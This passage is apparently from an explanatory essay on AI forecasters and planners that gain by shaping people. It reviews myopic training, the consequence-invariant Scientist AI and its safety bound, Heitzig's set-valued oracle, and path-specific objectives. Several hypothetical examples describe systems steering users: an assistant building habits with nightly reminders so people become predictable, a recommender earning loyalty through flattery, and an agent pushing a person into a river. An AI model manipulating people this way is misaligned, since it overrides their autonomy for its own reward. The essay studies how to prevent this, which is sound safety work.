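Training a system to be myopic withholds credit for later effects, so the system has no reason to build a person's habits with nightly reminders. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats myopia and counterfactual answers as separate properties, each of which can make an oracle ignore the consequences of its answers. A designer who wants to rule out both immediate and delayed influence needs both properties, because a myopic oracle scored on answers that people read can still choose one that comes true that day because they read it. Counterfactual answers alone also leave a gap, since an oracle that plans ahead can still build habits for later.

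Training on single steps does not guarantee a myopic system. Hudson lists four ways in which steering could still arise:

- The model searches for the answer with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets select between models by their results.
- A model trained on historical records generalises in an unintended way once it can influence outcomes.
- Developers use a training method that isn't based on gradients.

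Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training involved selection between models. Moving learners between environments reduced the problem but did not fully remove it.

A myopic planner also gives up useful probing. It would never make a bold proposal to a user who is probably reluctant, even when the information gained would make up for the first day's expected loss within three days.

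### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a more thorough attempt to remove the reward. The predictor is meant to forecast the effects of its own answers without preferring any of them. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad starting distribution and a fixed dataset. The dataset separates observed facts from claims so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. For example, a web page that denies the earth is round is entered as a record that someone wrote this.

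The main requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant". The dataset stays fixed during a training run, so nothing that happens after the system publishes a prediction can affect that run. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the model (checkpoints) based on how well each did after deployment. This rule would forbid the month-long test described earlier, in which a developer kept the versions of the assistant that earned the most.

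The predictor also has to treat published predictions as interventions. It can estimate $P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{announce } 70\%))$, the probability of an outcome if the system announces 70%, but no training signal flows back through the announcement. It therefore learns what an announcement would cause without being rewarded for causing it. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. If several would, it has to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

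Bengio and colleagues also state consequence-invariance as a mathematical symmetry. If relabelling future outcomes leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, training should treat the relabelled predictors exactly as it treated the originals. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and published forecasts can influence the direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't pull the number towards 5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would pull it towards −5. But it could pull the number towards 0, because that behaviour is its own mirror image.

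This exception matters for shaping because swapping "accept" and "decline" turns a habit of accepting into an equally predictable habit of declining, which would not expose a preference for predictable people. Other relabellings might expose it, and the explicit ban on rewarding results covers this case directly.

### The safety bound

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, but Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of this. The designer names a harm, and a guardrail withholds any prediction that the predictor itself estimates would raise the odds of that harm too much compared with giving no answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm above a set limit.

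The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, times the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the result depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot severely harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors probably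 wouldn't be independent, because a single false belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound weakens if harmful errors line up with changes in the model that training hardly penalises, and that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

### Do later datasets bring the incentive back?

Suppose a Scientist AI publishes forecasts for a year and people start to behave more predictably in response. The next training run uses a larger dataset that includes their new behaviour, and the new predictor has a lower loss. This looks like the feedback the design was meant to remove.

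Bengio and colleagues reply that no run rewards its own predictor for these effects. The first year's predictor gets no credit for them because its training is over. In the second run, the effects are ordinary observations in another fixed dataset. Every candidate in that run learns from the same records, so none has an advantage from having changed people earlier.

A design that removes the incentive to shape people within one training run may not remove it across a series of runs. Suppose a company runs two designs in different regions, and one happens to word its forecasts in a way that encourages habits. A year later, the company retrains each design on records from its own region. The design that encouraged habits has a loss of 0.47 bits and the other has a loss of 1 bit, so the company adopts the first everywhere. Both training runs followed the rules, but the company has in effect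 selected the design that made people more predictable. Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes should not influence the selection of future predictors, which would rule this out. But their theorem covers only one training process, and the company might think it was just comparing training losses. It could avoid the problem by comparing both designs on records from people who had seen neither one's forecasts.

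The reply also doesn't prevent changes that nobody selected. In the earlier weekend example, honest retraining raised the person's acceptance rate from 70% to 76.7% without any reward for the increase.

Bengio and colleagues leave the following outside their guarantee:

- harm from honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power
- misuse of accurate predictions
- starting assumptions or data collection that someone has engineered to steer people
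- several predictors that interact
- agents built on top of the predictor.

Their argument also assumes that many individually acceptable predictions don't add up to serious harm. Gradual shaping could violate that assumption, since each forecast may change a person only slightly. Like the classic Bayesian guarantee, the accuracy argument requires the problem to be realizable. So far, the design is a list of requirements and has no finished method for separating facts from claims.

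### Answering with a set

When any of several forecasts would come true if announced, a system can steer people through the rule it uses to choose among them. Heitzig's set-valued oracle removes this choice. The design still lets forecasts influence people, on the grounds that people ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, funding and effort fall, and the chance of success becomes 0.1. Announcing 0.9 would likewise make itself true, as would 0.8, though only precariously. Since all three answers would be accurate, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, and an oracle that picks one is making a decision about her company.

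The oracle could report a set of probabilities instead. An obvious requirement is that the resulting probability should lie within the announced set. But the set containing only 0.1 passes this test, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so someone would still have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 always passes too, and says nothing. Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader may narrow the answer down and act on any part of it, so the set should contain exactly the probabilities that could result from doing so. If $f(C')$ is the probability of success when readers act on the set $C'$, the answer $C$ must satisfy

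$$C \;=\; \{\,f(C') : C'\subseteq C\,\}$$

Several sets may satisfy this equation, but one of them, the least fixed point, is contained in all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that it exists, because enlarging $C$ can only add possibilities to the right-hand side. To find it, the oracle first works out what value would result if it gave no answer. It then adds the result of announcing that value, the results of announcing each combination of the values found so far, and so on. In some cases it must also include the limits of these sequences.

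The calculation is simplest if the answer has to be an interval, the reaction rises smoothly with the announced value, and announcing a range never produces a result outside those its individual values would produce. Without an answer, the start-up in Heitzig's example succeeds with probability 0.40. Announcing 0.40 would lower this to 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and repeating this brings the probability toward 0.10. Under these conditions the oracle reports the interval from 0.10 to 0.40. It has no choice of answer, because the designer fixed the rule in advance and the rule has only one result. If the announcement has no effect on the outcome, the interval shrinks to a single probability.

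The designer still has to choose which self-fulfilling values to include. The least set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because the starting value of 0.40 lies below the tipping point at 0.8. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling value, which gives 0.10 to 0.90. If a decision has a threshold of one half, such as whether to propose the bold plan, the least set is enough to decide because it lies entirely below the threshold, while the wider set spans it. A founder told "10% to 40%" may also give up on a company that could have reached 90%.

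The least set can also be irregular. When Heitzig assumed that ambiguity unsettles the founder, it ran from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points above that. The oracle also has to estimate reactions to announcements it never makes, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn those reactions. Heitzig suggests using this rule in the Scientist AI's scaffold instead of criteria such as the lowest predicted harm, although that scaffold publishes a single forecast rather than a set.

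### Planners that get no credit for changing people

A planner can't avoid influencing people by staying silent or by answering with a set. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the planner act but give it no credit for effects that pass through the person's state. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.

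The designer chooses a default action or policy and predicts how the delicate state $Z$ would develop under it. The planner then evaluates each possible action $a$ as if $Z$ developed in that way, whatever the action would really do to it. If $\bar a$ is the default, an ordinary planner and a path-specific one maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(a, Z_a)\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\bigr]$$

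An ordinary planner that looks 14 days ahead sends the nightly reminders because of the habit they create. A path-specific planner whose default is to send none plans as if no habit will form. It calculates a value of 70 with reminders and 77 without, so it sends none. If the person becomes predictable for some other reason, the planner can still use that predictability.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive, because no causal path from the action through the delicate state contributes to that objective. Their simplest test involves an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while the path-specific agent takes the long one. When the path-specific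 agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short path.

They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. The users' interests drifted less than with ordinary population-based training, accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing the incentive protects people only if they are robust to side effects, a property Farquhar and colleagues call "stability" and consider hard to prove.

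The method lowers the planner's reward by design. Over a year, the assistant that sends no reminders gets about 500 less reward than the one that builds the habit. The method also needs a model of what the person would have been like under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects along particular paths, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. A simpler version freezes the person's state at its current value, which works only if that state would have changed little anyway.

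### Which influence is legitimate

Someone has to decide which parts of a person are delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to gain from users' loyalty, assuming that building loyalty through good service is acceptable. A recommender might also build loyalty through flattery, and the method would fully reward it for doing so.

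The problem is worse for systems whose purpose is to change people. If a tutor's designer treats everything in the pupil's mind as delicate, the tutor's objective doesn't count what the pupil learns. The designer could let the tutor change knowledge and protect only preferences, but learning about a subject often makes people care about it. Path-specific objectives are appealing partly because nobody has to say which preferences are good, but the designer still has to say which changes the system may pursue, and that can depend on the same judgement.

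Consent is also hard to express in a causal diagram. Suppose one person asks the assistant to help them build an exercise habit, and another, who didn't ask, gets the same reminders because the habit would make the assistant's job easier. The arrows from reminders to habit to payoff are the same for both. The designer could remove exercise from the list of delicate states for the person who asked. The assistant would then have an incentive to build the habit, but it could also gain by making it more rigid than the person wanted, because a rigid habit is easier to plan around.
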